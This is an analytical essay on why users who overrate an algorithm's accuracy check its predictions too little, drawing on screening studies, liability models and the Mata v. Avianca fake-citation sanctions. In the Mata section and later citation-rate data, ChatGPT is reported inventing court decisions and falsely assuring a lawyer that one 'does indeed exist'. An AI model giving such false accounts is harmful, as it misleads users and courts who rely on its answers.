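# Overestimating an Algorithm's Accuracy and the Effort Spent Checking Its Predictions

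## When a prediction is worth checking

People overestimate an algorithm's accuracy when they believe its predictions are right more often than they are. Someone who receives a prediction can usually act on it right away or check it first. For example, a doctor can look at an X-ray that software has already labelled, and a lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot has cited. Nobody has time to check every prediction, so how much people check should depend on how often the algorithm errs. In practice it depends on how often they think it errs, so people who overestimate its accuracy will usually check too little.

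Economists who study liability for accidents, psychologists, and researchers in human–computer interaction have all written about people who check too little, using terms such as overreliance, automation bias and complacency. These terms describe behaviour that can have several causes, and a mistaken belief about accuracy is only one of them. The economists also ask whether a user who overrates an algorithm misjudges how much she would gain from a better one.

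### The terms and the rule

At a small clinic that X-rays sore wrists, an algorithm labels each film "fracture" or "no fracture", and the doctor on duty can go by the label or look at the film herself. The algorithm's true accuracy, p, is the probability that a label is right. The doctor doesn't know p. Her estimate of it is the perceived accuracy, p̂ (read "p-hat"). The true error rate is r = 1 − p, and the believed error rate is r̂ = 1 − p̂. She is a calibrated user if p̂ equals p, and she has an overestimation bias if p̂ is higher than p. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to an AI system, makes the same distinction.

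Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, define verification as the process of determining whether an answer is correct. For the doctor, this takes effort, but it can stop or correct a decision based on a wrong prediction. Fok and Weld point out that some answers can't be verified with any amount of effort, but the doctor can check a prediction about a wrist X-ray.

Suppose that the doctor goes by the label whenever she doesn't look. Looking then changes the outcome only if the label is wrong and she notices. She puts the chance of a wrong label at r̂. Call the chance that a check finds an error, when there is one, d. Call the loss that she avoids by finding it L (after subtracting whatever it costs to put the error right), and the cost of the check c. The value of checking, as she sees it, is r̂ × d × L, and she should check when

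r̂ × d × L > c.

The closest published version of this rule concerns scientific papers. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who can ignore a paper, verify it, or trust it without checking, with the author's reputation in place of p̂. In the clinic's terms, let G be the gain from acting on a correct label. Trusting the label yields p̂G − r̂L on average. Checking it first yields p̂G − r̂(1 − d)L − c, because checking misses a share 1 − d of the errors. The average benefit of checking over trusting is therefore r̂dL − c. G cancels because the doctor receives that gain either way.

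Suppose a missed fracture costs 1,000, checking a film costs 60, and a check catches 80% of the algorithm's errors. If the algorithm errs on 10% of films, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 80, so the doctor should check. If she believes the error rate is only 5%, a check seems to be worth 40, so she skips it. She saves 60 but gives up 80, for an expected loss of 20 per film.

The break-even error rate at these prices is 60 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 7.5%. An overestimate does harm only when it carries the doctor across that line:

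| True error rate | Believed error rate | True value of a check | Value as she sees it | What she does | Loss from the mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 80 | 64 | checks | 0 |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 40 | skips | 20 |
| 20% | 5% | 160 | 40 | skips | 100 |
| 5% | 1% | 40 | 8 | skips | 0 |

The bottom row deserves a second look. This doctor is badly wrong about the algorithm, by a factor of five, and she never checks. She is also doing exactly what a calibrated doctor would do. So neither a biased belief nor an absence of checking is enough to show a mistake; the two have to meet at a point where a check would have paid. (The all-or-nothing switch comes from treating a check as a single act. Where effort is graded, or where a check is a search for errors over time, a mistaken belief can shave some effort off without bringing it to zero.)

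### How good are checks?

The 0.8 is a common kind of assumption. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates a reader of search results who accepts, verifies or discards each item, and sets the chance that a verification judges the facts correctly at 0.80.

Evidence from breast screening suggests that this is generous. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked suspicious spots. The first reader was a commercial AI system in about half the cases and another radiologist in the rest. Across 1,760 readings, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first opinions (48%). They corrected 63% of the AI system's false alarms triggered by benign macrocalcifications (coarse calcium deposits), 46% of those triggered by benign microcalcifications,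 and only 21% of those triggered by benign masses.

If d = 0.48 in the wrist example, the check is worth 48 at a true error rate of 10%, which no longer covers its cost of 60. A doctor who knows that her second look finds about half of the errors is right to skip it, regardless of her opinion of the algorithm.

The same second readers also overturned 68 of the 1,314 first opinions that had been right, about 5%. The simple rule leaves out this risk. A fuller rule would subtract p̂ times the chance of overturning a right prediction times the harm of doing so. This term can matter for a very accurate algorithm, because nearly all the predictions the doctor sees are right, and she could wrongly overturn them.

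The rule also treats each prediction as a one-off, so it understates the value of an occasional check. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent, notes that as error rates drop, the value of a check comes less from catching errors and more from keeping the user's trust calibrated. A doctor who checks one film in fifty learns something about r̂ that is useful for the other forty-nine.

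### Which error rate?

A single accuracy figure for an algorithm that reads scans doesn't show the difference between its false-positive and false-negative rates, which can be large. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence in reading screening mammography* pools studies of AI systems that score mammograms for suspicion. With a low threshold for flagging a scan, the false-positive proportion was 71.83% and the false-negative proportion was 0.02%. With a high threshold, they were 10.77% and 0.12%. A radiologist deciding whether to check an all-clear needs to know how often all-clears are wrong, and overall accuracy may be a poor guide to that.

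That rate depends on the cases as well as on the algorithm. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, work through an example from engineering, in which a classifier looks for damage in X-ray images of welds and a manual evaluation costs £350 per image. They compare manual evaluation of every weld with full automation and with a hybrid, which sends a weld to an inspector only when the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects. The hybrid leaves every "no anomaly" label unchecked. If cracking were the only defect around, it would be the better choice overall only where more than 87.2% of welds were sound, because the rarer the cracks, the fewer of them hide behind a clean label. (The comparison assumes an inspector who never errs, which the authors themselves call unrealistic.)

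### Why the ratio matters more than the gap

People usually describe an algorithm by its accuracy, such as 95%, 99% or 99.9%, but the value of checking a prediction is proportional to the algorithm's error rate. If the true error rate r is m times the believed rate r̂ (m = r / r̂, the understatement factor), a check is worth m times what the user thinks.

The same overestimate, in percentage points, matters more when the algorithm is more accurate. One user believes an algorithm is 70% accurate when the truth is 69.1%, and another believes 99.9% when the truth is 99%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points. The first user believes the error rate is 30% when it is 30.9%, so m, the true error rate divided by the believed one, is 1.03, and the mistake will hardly ever change what she does. The second believes the error rate is 0.1% when it is 1%, so her m is 10 and she sees only a tenth of a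 check's value. With a loss of 20,000, a detection chance of 0.8 and a cost of 60, a check is worth 160 to her, but she values it at 16 and skips it.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives an example in which the believed success rate is 0.70 and the true rate is 0.65. That gap is more than five times as wide, but m is only about 1.17. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, makes the corresponding point that on public model leaderboards, the step from 90% to 99% looks large and the step from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny, yet each cuts errors tenfold.

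Overestimation can therefore be most damaging, in proportion, where algorithms are already very accurate, and it is also hardest to notice there. A user who follows 100 predictions from an algorithm that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of seeing no errors (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), so her experience will often be consistent with 99.9% or even perfect accuracy. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule of thumb to calculate how many predictions she would need to check. To be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than some level, she needs to check roughly three divided by that level without finding an error. That is about 300 predictions for an error rate of 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

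A large m does harm when losses are large enough for rare errors to matter, but it doesn't make a check worthwhile by itself. If a wrong prediction costs 1,000, the check in the 99% case is worth 8, while the user believes it is worth 0.8. If the check costs 60, she is right to skip it on either figure.

### When overrating an algorithm leads to more checking

So far, we have assumed that the doctor follows the label by default, but some users would not. For example, a clinic may have sent every patient with a sore wrist to a specialist before it had the algorithm, and its doctor will keep doing so unless she trusts the algorithm's "no fracture" label. Compared with referring the patient, following a right label gains her 20, the price of an unneeded referral, and following a wrong one loses her 100. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the check is always right.

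Rejecting the label and referring the patient yields 0, following the label without checking yields 20p̂ − 100(1 − p̂), and checking it yields 20p̂ minus the effort of checking. If she would otherwise follow the label, the check avoids a loss of 100 when the label is wrong, so it is worth 100(1 − p̂). If she would otherwise reject it, the check gains her 20 when the label is right, so it is worth 20p̂. In general, with L for the loss and G for the gain, a perfect check is worth the smaller of (1 − p̂)L and p̂G.

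At p̂ = 0.70 she would reject the label, and a check is worth 14. At p̂ = 0.80 she would still reject it, but a check is worth 16, so her higher opinion of the algorithm has made checking more attractive. At p̂ = 0.95 she would follow the label, and a check is worth only 5. The value of a check peaks at p̂ = L / (L + G), here 0.833, where she is indifferent between following and rejecting. A check that finds only 80% of errors follows the same pattern, with lower values of 8, 12 and 4.

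Kuhle's readers behave this way. They ignore papers by authors with low reputations, trust those by authors with high reputations, and check only those in between. This middle range narrows from both ends as checking takes more effort. The idea was used in medicine long before anyone applied it to AI. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds for a diagnostic test. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, a doctor rules the disease out without testing, and if it is above the upper one, she treats without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test helps only if its result can move the probability of disease across the threshold at which the doctor would change the treatment.

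The effect of an overestimate depends on its size and on the true accuracy. Suppose a perfect check costs the doctor 10, so that she checks whenever her estimate p̂ is between 0.50 and 0.90. If the true accuracy is 0.45 and she believes it is 0.60, she checks labels that a calibrated doctor would reject, which wastes only 1 per film. If she believes it is 0.95, she follows the labels without checking, at an expected loss of 46 per film. The calibrated doctor doesn't check in this second case either, so counting checks would not reveal any difference between them.

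People can also put in extra effort without holding any mistaken belief. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2020) model a decision maker with limited attention and find that input from a highly accurate machine can lead her to put in more effort. This happens when time pressure or multitasking constrains her most.

It is hard to say how often the reversal occurs outside models. It requires a user who has the algorithm's output and would discard it if she couldn't check it. For people who already use a tool routinely, the better default assumption seems to be the ordinary direction, in which a higher p̂ leads to less checking.

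### Other reasons for checking little

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

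Ten right answers in a row may well have raised p̂. But no patient's treatment depended on these readings, careful reading is hard work, and a suggestion on the screen can influence what a reader sees even if she has a fair idea of how reliable it is. The fall in correct ratings isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the rule helps sort them because most of the rival explanations affect a different term in it.

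Low personal stakes reduce L, because the user's decision depends on the loss she expects to bear herself, which may be only a fraction of the total. If a missed fracture means a loss of 1,000 for the patient and 300 for the doctor, a check is worth 24 to the doctor at the true error rate of 10%, and she skips it even though her view of the algorithm is accurate. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and some of those who didn't check said that they used AI only for entertainment or for nothing important. In a qualitative study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants described adjusting their checks to the likely consequences of an error.

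c is higher when checking takes more time or effort. Some of Kelley's respondents said that they used AI to be quick and that checking was an extra step; one blamed laziness. Missing expertise also raises c because it makes a check slower. It makes the check less likely to succeed too, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* names it as the apparent reason in most cases where people didn't verify. The experimental evidence on effort is fairly direct. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) changed how often people accepted wrong AI answers by changing the effort and reward involved, without telling them anything about the system's accuracy.

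Inattention doesn't fit any single term, because an inattentive user isn't applying the rule at all. A driver whose car steers itself for an hour may know that it can fail and still be slow to take the wheel. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, distinguish this difficulty in staying alert from automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than one's own judgment. The two can still overlap, because they allow that inattention in their model may reflect excessive optimism about what the AI can handle alone, which is close to overestimating its accuracy. It may instead reflect excessive optimism about how fast one can refocus, which is a mistake about oneself rather than the AI.

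Users check less if they believe they will notice errors on an ordinary read, whereas overrating d, the power of a deliberate check, would make them check more. Suppose the doctor correctly believes that 10% of predictions are wrong, but thinks that a glance at the label and the patient will expose half of the errors. She then expects only 5% of predictions to have errors left for a proper check to find. The value she places on that check falls to 40 and she skips it, as does the doctor who overrates the algorithm. In Kelley's survey, 11% of those who answered the question on checking said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This policy works only as well as the user's sense of what looks suspicious.

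There is little evidence that people overestimate their ability to check predictions. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) found that on the hardest of four mathematical problems, participants' belief that the solution was correct exceeded actual accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and their confidence that they could prove it correct was only 13.8 points lower than that belief. But this was a pilot with 23 people in its final wave and no control group. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI advice too little rather than too much.

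Questionnaires about trust won't show which cause is responsible. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked them before acting, and found a correlation of 0.01. Excluding five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation was −0.12, still not distinguishable from zero. This gives only limited reason for caution about the rule as a description of what people do, because each attitude was measured with a single question and the checking was self-reported. More importantly, general trust isn't the same as p̂. A person can trust a chatbot in general, believe that it gets one answer in ten wrong, and check whatever matters.

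Lijo discusses an experiment in which management consultants received an AI model for a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Consultants who overrated the model would behave this way, but so would consultants who rated it correctly and had little to lose from a wrong answer in an experiment. Changing one term of the rule at a time would provide better evidence. Lijo suggests varying the stakes or telling participants the model's error rate on the task.

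## Lawyers who filed citations invented by chatbots

A court can ask a user under oath what he believed, though it can't vary one term of the rule at a time. In the best-known example, a personal-injury suit in New York, two lawyers relied on decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes what they did and how they explained it.

### What the lawyers filed

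Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal cases, and the firm had no account with the larger services, Westlaw and LexisNexis. He asked ChatGPT, which he had never used before and took for a kind of "super search engine", and it supplied such cases. On March 1, 2023 his colleague Peter LoDuca filed the resulting document, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court.

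Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz testified that when he read this, he still believed that ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He thought the missing decisions were unpublished or hard to get.

Schwartz could have looked up a case in a few minutes, since he knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation. He did search for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. (His testimony leaves it unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before April 25, when LoDuca gave the court what were supposed to be the texts of the decisions.) Even reading the excerpt would have helped, since it begins with a wrongful-death claim and moves on to a man who missed a flight because of overbooking. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it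 answered that the case "does indeed exist". Asking took little effort too, but it had almost no chance of revealing an error.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

### A believed error rate of zero

If Schwartz described his belief accurately, he thought there was no chance that ChatGPT would invent a case. The value of checking is the believed error rate times the chance of catching an error times the loss, so by his estimate checking for invented cases had no value, however large the loss. A threatened fine of $5 million would have given him no more reason to check than one of $5,000, but being told that ChatGPT invents cases would have given him a reason.

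Evidence can't change a probability of exactly zero either, at least for someone who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose a lookup fails for every invented case and for one genuine case in ten. A lawyer who thinks that one citation in 1,000 is invented should, after one failed lookup, put the chance that the case is invented at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1), or about 1%, ten times her starting figure. A lawyer who starts at zero stays at zero and has to explain each failed lookup some other way, much as Schwartz said he did.

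Castel didn't accept that Schwartz still believed this by April 25. By then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court couldn't find the cases either, and failed to find *Varghese* himself. Castel concluded that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that two of the cases did not exist and avoided confirming it, which the law calls conscious avoidance. This finding concerns the April submission, and Castel made no similar finding about what Schwartz believed on March 1.

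LoDuca made a different mistake. He read the March document for style, opened none of the cases, and trusted the work of a colleague he had known for more than 25 years.

### How low the belief has to be

Most lawyers who skip a check presumably believe the error rate is small but not zero. Suppose that looking up a citation takes $30 of a lawyer's time, that an invented citation costs her $5,000 (the *Mata* penalty), and that a lookup always exposes an invented case. Skipping the lookup then saves her money on average only if fewer than 0.6% of citations (30 / 5,000) are invented.

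Courts penalise a filing rather than each citation in it, but this barely changes the result. If a lawyer must check all ten citations in a brief for $300 or check none, and filing one or more invented citations costs her $5,000 in total, checking breaks even when each citation has a 0.62% chance of being invented.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) measured how often ChatGPT invents citations. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as invented if it matched no real case or if the case at that reference had a different name.

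| Model and period | Invented citations | Value of one lookup | Measured rate ÷ 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | about 25% | $1,250 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | $62 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | $329 | 11 |

The last column gives the smallest understatement factor that could lead a lawyer to skip the lookup at these prices. With GPT-3.5, she would have had to believe the error rate was less than a fortieth of the true rate. With the best GPT-4o release, believing it was half the true rate would have been enough, and if a lookup had cost her more than $62, she could have skipped it even if she had known the true rate. The error rates come from prompts modelled on filings that had already got people into trouble, and the test didn't include models released in 2026.

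Some widely quoted figures are much higher, but they include several kinds of false answers, so they can't be compared with the 0.6%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of questions about federal cases and Llama 2 on 88%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools.

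### The record since *Mata*

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations. It includes a few cases where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database held 1,398 cases in May 2026. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 by October 19, 1,264 of them from 2026.

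Most of the American entries in the database don't involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells access to legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026 and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. In 885 of them (59%), the filers represented themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. The rest include judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

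In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 of the American lawyer cases decided up to October 2025 and found that 90% were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms are common in the profession, so this alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless. They are also the most likely to lack a full research subscription, as Schwartz's firm did.

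Penalties have typically stayed modest. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204, including awards of the other side's legal fees. It found a professional sanction in 116. In April 2026 Scott, in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations* (2026), ordered a lawyer to pay $5,000 and take further training. The lawyer had asked to pay $950, arguing that he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions, according to an excerpt from the ruling on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. In October a New York judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, as Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

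### Is ignorance still a good explanation?

Like Schwartz, lawyers in the early cases repeatedly claimed that they hadn't known AI could fabricate information, or that they had taken the tool for something like Westlaw, according to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026). In February 2026, Elrod wrote for a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026) that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She pointed to years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. The lawyer in that case had filed a brief with 16 fabricated quotations, and paid $2,500.

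Elrod was ruling on what counts as an excuse, not on what lawyers believe. Some lawyers may still not have heard that chatbots invent citations. A California lawyer fined $10,000 in 2025 said he hadn't known that generative AI often invents sources, according to 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, which collected explanations from court files. Still, it is much less plausible in 2026 than in early 2023 that a lawyer would think AI tools never make errors. It is more plausible that a lawyer would underestimate how often they do. One lawyer in the collection, who had ignored a warning from the research service Lexis to double-check its AI tool's citations, said they had "never had a problem" with the tool before.

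Most of the other explanations don't require any mistake about AI. The most common one, 404 Media found, was to blame an assistant. A lawyer signing a colleague's draft might know that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations are invented, but skip her own lookup because she trusts the colleague to catch at least 91% of those, leaving less than 0.6% of the citations invented. In one case from the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a new lawyer wrote a memorandum with AI, a senior lawyer in New York passed it on without reading the cases, and local counsel signed and filed it without reading them either. Courts don't always penalise the last person in such a chain. In November 2026, as Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware judge sanctioned two lawyers but not their local counsel, who had received the filing at the last minute.

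Lawyers also often blame time pressure. One in Indiana blamed a three-day deadline, and Liu and colleagues list several filings in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason. This explanation is not very convincing for invented cases. With GPT-5.1, a lookup is worth $329, so skipping it would make sense only if a deadline raised the cost of the lawyer's time to about eleven times the $30 assumed here.

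This explanation fits subtler errors better. Elrod observed that the problem is now often a false quotation or statement of law attributed to a real case, and Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database involve a real authority that doesn't support the point. Someone has to read the case to catch such an error, because confirming that it exists isn't enough. If reading it takes $150 of the lawyer's time, the break-even error rate rises to 3%. Newer models also add to the work by citing more cases per document, including less famous ones that a lawyer is less likely to know already.

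Low expected penalties may matter more than either. A lawyer loses the $5,000 only if someone notices and a judge fines her, so she should multiply it by the chance of that happening. With GPT-5.1's error rate and a $30 lookup, a lawyer with accurate beliefs would skip the check if she thought that chance was below 9%. With the best GPT-4o release, she would skip it below 49%. A lawyer in Hawaii who was sanctioned $100 told 404 Media that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree and that it is only a problem for those who get caught.

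This explanation has two limits. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the citations against them, and Avianca's needed only two weeks. A sanctioned lawyer may also lose clients or face suspension, and if the whole loss is $50,000, the 9% falls to 0.9%. Low penalties therefore best explain the behaviour of lawyers who expect nobody to check, or who think little about losses beyond the fine.

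Some lawyers may not have realised there was anything to check. In a case from the Delaware Courts (2026), counsel used an AI tool to revise the text of a brief and admitted filing it without verifying the citations. Someone who thinks of the tool as an editor may not consider how often its citations are wrong.

### What a court record shows about a belief

Court records are good evidence of what a lawyer did and what she had been told by then. Castel could test Schwartz's claimed belief against his prompts to ChatGPT, his testimony about the failed search, and the dates of each warning. Schwartz also said he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase. This is a little inconsistent with a belief in zero error, since someone who is certain has no reason to confirm anything, but he may have just wanted the full text.

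A lawyer's own account is weaker evidence, because she gives it after being caught and has a reason to claim ignorance. Because Judge Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, the law he applied allowed them only for bad faith, so an honest belief that ChatGPT couldn't invent cases was a defence. Once judges stopped accepting this defence, lawyers had less reason to offer it, so a shift towards blaming deadlines and assistants wouldn't prove that beliefs had changed.

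A lawyer must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. A court can find that she made none without deciding whether she thought the chatbot's error rate was 0.1% or 10%.

The database also cannot show how common overestimation is. It leaves out lawyers who trusted a chatbot and happened to get real citations, those who filed invented citations that nobody noticed, and those who checked and removed them. Even for the lawyers it includes, the chatbot's true error rate is usually unknown, because 466 of Vaquill's 587 entries list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

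## The 2022 liability model: a user who overrates an algorithm but expects diminishing returns

In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) model a user who buys an algorithm's predictions and may injure a third party by acting on a wrong one. They ask how a policymaker should divide liability between the user and the algorithm's developer. Their model specifies both the algorithm's true accuracy and the user's belief about it, so they can work out the effects of the difference. The user has an overestimation bias, meaning she thinks the algorithm is more accurate than it is. She also understands that improvements add less as an algorithm gets better. Because she thinks this one is already very good, she underestimates how much an improvement would add.

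### Predicting the state and judging the payoffs

The model relies on the distinction between prediction and judgment in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019). A prediction is information about the state of the world, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment is the effortful thinking a person does to work out the payoff of each action in each state, such as what a bank loses by refusing an honest customer or paying a thief. In this framework, an algorithm can make predictions, but only a person can exercise judgment. The framework draws on a model by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud in which judgment is a thought experiment that takes time.

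Obidzinski and Oytana add the injured third party and the mistaken belief. Suppose the user is a doctor deciding whether to give a patient an intensive treatment. Treating is the "risky" decision and not treating is the "safe" one. In the good state the patient has the disease. In the bad state he doesn't, and the treatment would harm him. The two states are equally likely.

The safe decision always pays the user zero. In either state, the risky decision pays her w with probability v and nothing otherwise. In the bad state, it also causes someone else a harm h, which is larger than her expected gain, vw.

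The policymaker moves first and sets α, the share of the harm that the user must pay for; the developer pays for the remaining 1 − α. The developer then chooses a price and the algorithm's quality x, on a scale from 0 to 1. At zero quality the algorithm is no better than a coin toss. Each further unit of quality raises its accuracy p(x) by less than the last and costs the developer more. The user then decides whether to buy. If the prediction is favourable, meaning the good state, she either makes a judgment effort, at a cost of k, or makes none.

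The user's final decision is always the safe one after an unfavourable prediction. After a favourable prediction, she takes the risky decision unless she has learned through judgment that it would yield nothing in the good state.

A doctor who makes judgment effort learns whether the patient would benefit from the treatment if he were ill. She doesn't look at the scan again, so the prediction is just as likely to be wrong. But if the patient is too frail to benefit, she doesn't treat him, so a false alarm can't hurt him. If v is 0.5, h is 100 and the algorithm is 90% accurate, a doctor who acts on every favourable prediction causes an expected harm of 10 per favourable prediction. A doctor who makes the effort goes ahead only half the time, so the expected harm falls to 5.

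Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same protection. In their version, a person who discovers a hidden drawback of the risky action chooses the safe action instead, which protects her from an unreliable prediction.

### When the effort is worth making

After a favourable prediction, the effort changes the decision only if it reveals that the risky decision would pay nothing in the good state. The probability of this is 1 − v. If the prediction is right, switching to the safe decision then costs the user nothing, since both decisions pay zero. If the prediction is wrong, which she thinks has probability 1 − p̂, switching spares her αh in liability but gives up the vw that she could have expected to gain in the bad state. The effort is therefore worth

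(1 − p̂)(1 − v)(αh − vw)

to her, and she makes it if its cost k is no higher than this threshold. The formula has the same form as the general checking rule: a believed error rate, times the chance that the effort changes the decision, times the loss avoided.

If w is 20 and the user bears all the harm (α = 1), the threshold at a true accuracy of 0.90 is 0.10 × 0.5 × (100 − 10) = 4.5. If she believes the accuracy is 0.95, her threshold falls to 2.25. With an effort cost of 3, a calibrated user makes the effort, while the biased user skips it and loses 1.5 on average for each favourable prediction. Both users make the effort when its cost is 2 and skip it when its cost is 5.

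The threshold halves along with the believed error rate because judgment, in this model, has value only when the prediction is wrong. This is because the model assumes that an unrewarding treatment has a payoff of zero in the good state, the same as no treatment. If treating an ill patient who can't benefit had a payoff of −5 for the doctor instead, judgment would also have value when the prediction is right, and the same overestimate would lower that value only from 6.75 to about 4.6. In the 2018 version by Agrawal and colleagues, a hidden cost can make the risky action worse than the safe one even in the good state. Better prediction then makes looking for hidden costs more valuable, because the user takes the risky action more often. So the strong link between overrated accuracy and low effort is partly a result of the payoffs Obidzinski and Oytana chose.

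They also remark that a stronger bias raises the threshold, rather than lowering it, when the user's share of liability is low. The algebra is correct, but the reversal doesn't change what anyone does. The last bracket, αh − vw, is negative when α is below vw/h, which is 10% here. At α = 5%, the threshold is −0.25 for the calibrated user and −0.125 for the biased one. Both thresholds are negative, so neither user makes the effort if it has a positive cost.

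The value of effort is negative because the decision rule is fixed. At α = 5%, acting on a wrong prediction costs the user 5 in liability but brings her 10 on average, so a rule that makes her choose the safe decision can leave her worse off for having checked. If she could use what she learned as she liked, checking could never be worth less than zero. She would switch to the safe decision only if she found that the risky one paid nothing in either state. The effort would then be worth 0.125 to the calibrated user and about 0.06 to the biased one, so overrating the algorithm would again lower the value of checking, as it ordinarily does.

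### Paying too much

A user who doesn't plan to make the effort values a favourable prediction at vw − (1 − p̂)αh. Half of all predictions are favourable, and the rest lead to the safe decision, which she would have taken without the algorithm. She will therefore pay at most half of that value for a prediction, and the bias raises this maximum by ½(p̂ − p)αh.

In the case above with an effort cost of 3, the biased user expects to gain 10 and to pay 5 in liability for each favourable prediction, so she will pay up to 2.50 for a prediction. Her expected liability is actually 10, so the prediction is worth nothing to her as she uses it. A calibrated user would make the effort and pay up to 0.75 for the same prediction.

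The developer in the model is a monopolist and charges the full 2.50. The overpayment only moves money from the user to the developer, so it doesn't itself make society poorer. But in this example the algorithm creates no value the way the user uses it, so whatever the developer spent on it was wasted. Because of the overpayment, the developer still makes a profit if it spent less than 2.50 per prediction.

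A monopolist has no reason to correct a belief that it profits from. Obidzinski and Oytana suggest that a firm with a few rivals might want to correct users' beliefs about the rivals' products. Price competition would not be enough, because they find that it lowers the price but does not change quality or effort.

### Why she expects too little from a better algorithm

How much effort the user makes, and how much she overpays, depends on the level of p̂. The developer's choice of quality depends on its slope, because a buyer pays more for a better algorithm only to the extent that she thinks it is better. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that perceived accuracy lies above true accuracy, rises more slowly with quality, and still shows diminishing returns. They give one formula that fits:

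p̂(x) = (1 − ε)p(x) + ε × (the highest attainable accuracy).

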